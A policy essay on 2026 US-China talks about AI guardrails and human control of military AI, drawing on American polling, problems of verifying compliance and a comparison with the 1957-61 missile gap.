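After the meeting Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He said "we didn't get into the definition" of "minimum", according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an account of the interview by the news aggregator BigGo Finance. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI.

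Bessent described that agreement in two ways in one interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any" military decisions that AI makes, but also that AI should not be autonomous for "major" military actions. A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break the first rule but might not break the second. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

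China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It doesn't mention minimum guardrails or a military agreement. Xi's statement is compatible with what Bessent described, but it gives only his own position, not a joint commitment. In the clearest earlier commitment of this kind, which was narrower, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

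### How binding each step is

| Step in 2026 | What the two sides have | What would hold them to it |
|---|---|---|
| "Strategic stability" (May) | A shared phrase with two meanings | Nothing specific |
| AI dialogue (September) | An agreement to keep meeting | Either side can stop attending |
| Incident channel (September) | An agreement to set one up, with no public definition of an incident | Each side's wish to hear from the other |
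| Military crisis memorandum (September) | An agreement to sign one | Political promises, since a memorandum of this kind is normally not a treaty |
| "Minimum guardrails" (November) | Trump's remark in an interview | Nothing, until someone defines them |
| Humans in military decisions (November) | Bessent's account, with no published text | Nothing that outsiders can check |
| Chip restrictions (November) | American rules on exports and remote access | American law, with penalties for companies |

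Only the chip restrictions, which are an instrument of competition, have legal force. The other steps can still be useful. A phone line set up before an AI incident can stop a misunderstanding from growing if each government blames the other. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that working-level engagement and crisis mechanisms could make the stability of the relationship more durable. But none of the agreements limits how fast either country develops AI.

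American officials' statements about these steps are some evidence about public opinion. Bessent went on television and listed the military agreement among the trip's main achievements, and Trump told NBC about the guardrails without being asked. Politicians don't usually boast about things they expect voters to punish. Both men also took a tough tone, however. Bessent praised Trump's "very firm line" on chips and said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. They may have been trying to avoid looking soft, in which case public opinion affected how they presented the deal but didn't prevent it.

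Trump gave a different explanation for his reluctance in September, saying he didn't want new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He could have been using this strategic reason to hide a worry about voters, since a politician whose voters were demanding a race would be expected to say publicly that he was standing up to China. His statement therefore doesn't settle whether public opinion influenced him.

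### What Americans wanted from the summits

YouGov interviewed 1,000 Americans for American Compass between 1 and 5 May, just before the Beijing summit. Asked what Trump should do there, 66% wanted a deal to increase economic cooperation and 12% wanted a hard line that would further separate the two economies. The question did not mention AI.

American Compass classed 39% of those polled as strong hawks, meaning they saw China as a rival or adversary, opposed Chinese investment in the United States and opposed at least some chip exports. Even this group preferred cooperation by 55% to 24%. So roughly one American in five (0.39 × 0.55 ≈ 0.21) held all three views and still wanted Trump to come home with a deal. American Compass campaigns for a complete ban on sales of advanced AI chips to China, so it had no obvious reason to produce this result.

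The public is much firmer about chips. After reading arguments on both sides, 58% would ban all sales of AI chips to China, 33% would sell only older ones, and 9% would sell the most advanced. Republicans supported a full ban more than Democrats did, 67% to 50%. At least 24% of respondents (66 + 58 − 100) must have wanted both the economic deal and the full ban.

When asked to choose a reason, those who wanted restrictions most often said that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian government. Fewer than one in five chose the argument that America is in a race and should build the biggest possible lead. Support for a chip ban is therefore weak evidence of support for racing. Some supporters of a ban might accept a safety agreement that kept dangerous systems out of Beijing's hands and also slowed American AI development.

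A later poll shows the same mixture with different questions. YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), a survey of 1,068 adults in the week after the summit, found that 35% wanted a closer relationship with China and 15% a more distant one. The others wanted no change or weren't sure. But 53% thought American companies should not share AI research with Chinese companies, and only 10% thought they should. By comparison, 39% favoured sharing medical research.

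That result could cause trouble for the new dialogue. Bessent's plan to exchange ways of testing advanced models is meant to make both countries' systems safer, but an opponent could call it handing AI research to China, and the 53% might agree. No pollster seems to have asked about the dialogue in neutral terms, so it isn't clear which description the public would accept.

Public opinion and the Shenzhen agreement are closest on military AI. The University of Maryland poll that found 74% support for a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons ran from 30 July to 7 August 2025, more than a year before the agreement. The university's Program for Public Consultation asked 1,202 adults to weigh arguments that experts from both sides had reviewed. Between 60% and 64% found the arguments against a treaty convincing, while 74% to 81% found the arguments in favour convincing. Some respondents therefore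 supported a treaty even though they found arguments against it convincing.

The American government opposed such a ban at the time and had been developing autonomous weapons under its Replicator programme since 2023. A 74% majority did not bring it even to negotiate, probably because few of those people would change their vote over the issue. The treaty they supported would also ban developing the weapons, which goes much further than what Bessent described.

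These polls suggest that the American public would accept a wide range of policies but oppose giving China technology. They are hard to reconcile with the idea that public fear is holding the government back from talks. But public support might not survive a month of adverts accusing a named politician of surrendering to Beijing, which none of the respondents had seen.

### What else stands in the way

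Even a government with no fear of voters would need a way to check that its rival was complying. Satellite images can show a data centre but not what its chips are computing. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a partial answer in 2023. Specialised chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and developers would keep records of the training run. Inspectors could then check whether the snapshots matched the records. They would need access to the chips, which neither government has offered.

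The Shenzhen promise would be even harder to verify. A drone that waits for a human to approve each strike can look exactly like one that doesn't, and the difference may be a software setting that an operator could change in seconds.

Katzke and Futerman's table can illustrate how much verification could matter. In the version where mutual restraint is worth only 3, holding back is the better choice only if p, the chance that the rival also holds back, is above 50%. A country that holds back alone gets 0. Suppose that inspectors would catch a cheating rival with probability d, early enough for the country to restart its own programme and get 1, the same as in an open race. Holding back is then worth 3p + d(1 − p), and racing is worth 1 + p, so holding back is better when p is above (1 − d)/(2 − d). A 90% chance of catching cheats lowers the threshold to about 9% (0.1 ÷ 1.1). On these assumptions,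 a government could sign a deal with a rival it deeply distrusted. No advertising campaign could plausibly change trust by as much as good inspections would reduce the trust a deal requires.

Distrust does more damage without inspections. The memo about stolen AI and the doubts about Chinese compliance recorded in the New Majority poll both lower p. Beijing also has reason for doubt, since Washington tightened chip controls three days before a summit about stability.

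AI laboratories and chipmakers have different interests, but neither has much to gain from an agreement to build less AI. The laboratories gain from the argument that they must stay ahead, which Bessent repeated when he called their lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Chipmakers gain from selling to China. For now, Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, is the most advanced that Chinese buyers can get with a licence, and Bessent said they had ordered few.

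Thirty-four of the 100 senators can block a treaty, because ratification needs a two-thirds vote. Congress can also restrict cooperation directly. Since 2011, the Wolf Amendment has barred NASA from using its funds to work with the Chinese government without special approval. A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but the next president can drop it, as Trump did in 2018 with Obama's nuclear deal with Iran. Beijing therefore has little reason to make major concessions in return for a promise that might end when the next president takes office.

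### The missile gap of 1957 to 1961

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. Over the next three years many Americans came to believe, wrongly, that the Soviets had, or would soon have, far more long-range missiles than the United States. This was one of the clearest cases of a democracy overestimating a rival's capability.

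Several people spread the belief in a missile gap with the Soviet Union. The Gaither Report, written in secret for President Dwight Eisenhower, warned of a dangerous gap, and its contents leaked to newspapers within weeks. Official intelligence estimates projected that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The columnist Joseph Alsop forecast in 1958 that they would have 2,000 by 1963, against 130 American ones. Senator Stuart Symington, who had run the Air Force, got some of his figures from Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas missile. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out rockets like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960.

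Eisenhower suspected that the missile gap didn't exist. American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union and found few missiles. But the flights were secret, so he could not show the public the photographs, and they didn't cover enough of the country to end the argument inside the government.

The public believed in the missile gap but did not demand much because of it. In Gallup polls of the period, more Americans said the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles than said the United States was. Yet in early 1960 only about a fifth told Gallup that the country was spending too little on defence, and nearly half thought the amount was about right. Kennedy won the popular vote by less than 0.2 percentage points, so even a tiny effect from the missile gap could have decided the election, but so could almost anything else that happened in the campaign.

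The belief in a missile gap collapsed within a year. In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters privately that there was no gap, and the White House quickly distanced itself from the remark. Photographs from the first spy satellites settled the question. By September, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had between 10 and 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles, while the United States had several dozen. The true Soviet number was probably even lower.

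The United States expanded its missile forces anyway. Kennedy asked Congress in March 1961 for more Polaris missile submarines and for the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles twice as fast. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles on land and 656 on submarines. Eisenhower had started these programmes, so the missile gap scare did not create them, but it probably made them larger. In *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), David Halberstam tells how Kennedy's staff argued that 450 Minutemen would do as well as 950. McNamara agreed, but said that 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress without getting "murdered". If the story is accurate, a belief the government knew to be false still affected policy because of how officials expected legislators to react. The Soviets built up in turn, and passed the American number of land-based missiles around 1970.

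The scare did not stop arms control altogether. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests from late 1958 until September 1961, at the height of the scare. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect those tests from outside the other's territory. The treaty left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow.

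Kennedy also changed public opinion before the Senate voted on the test ban treaty. He gave a speech about peace with the Soviets in June 1963 and backed a public campaign for the treaty, and in Louis Harris's polls approval rose from about half in July to about 80% by September. The Senate then approved it by 80 votes to 19. The two countries didn't agree to limit the missiles themselves until 1972, under Richard Nixon, a hawk. Each side relied on its own satellites to check the other's compliance.

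Americans may be making a similar mistake about capability now. Far more of them think China leads in AI than think the United States does, but Bessent, who sees the intelligence, said in November that Chinese chips were probably many years behind. This mistake should be easier to correct in one respect, because anyone can test the models that companies release, whereas Eisenhower's evidence was secret. Systems that governments or laboratories have built but not released are harder to observe, and satellites can't photograph them.
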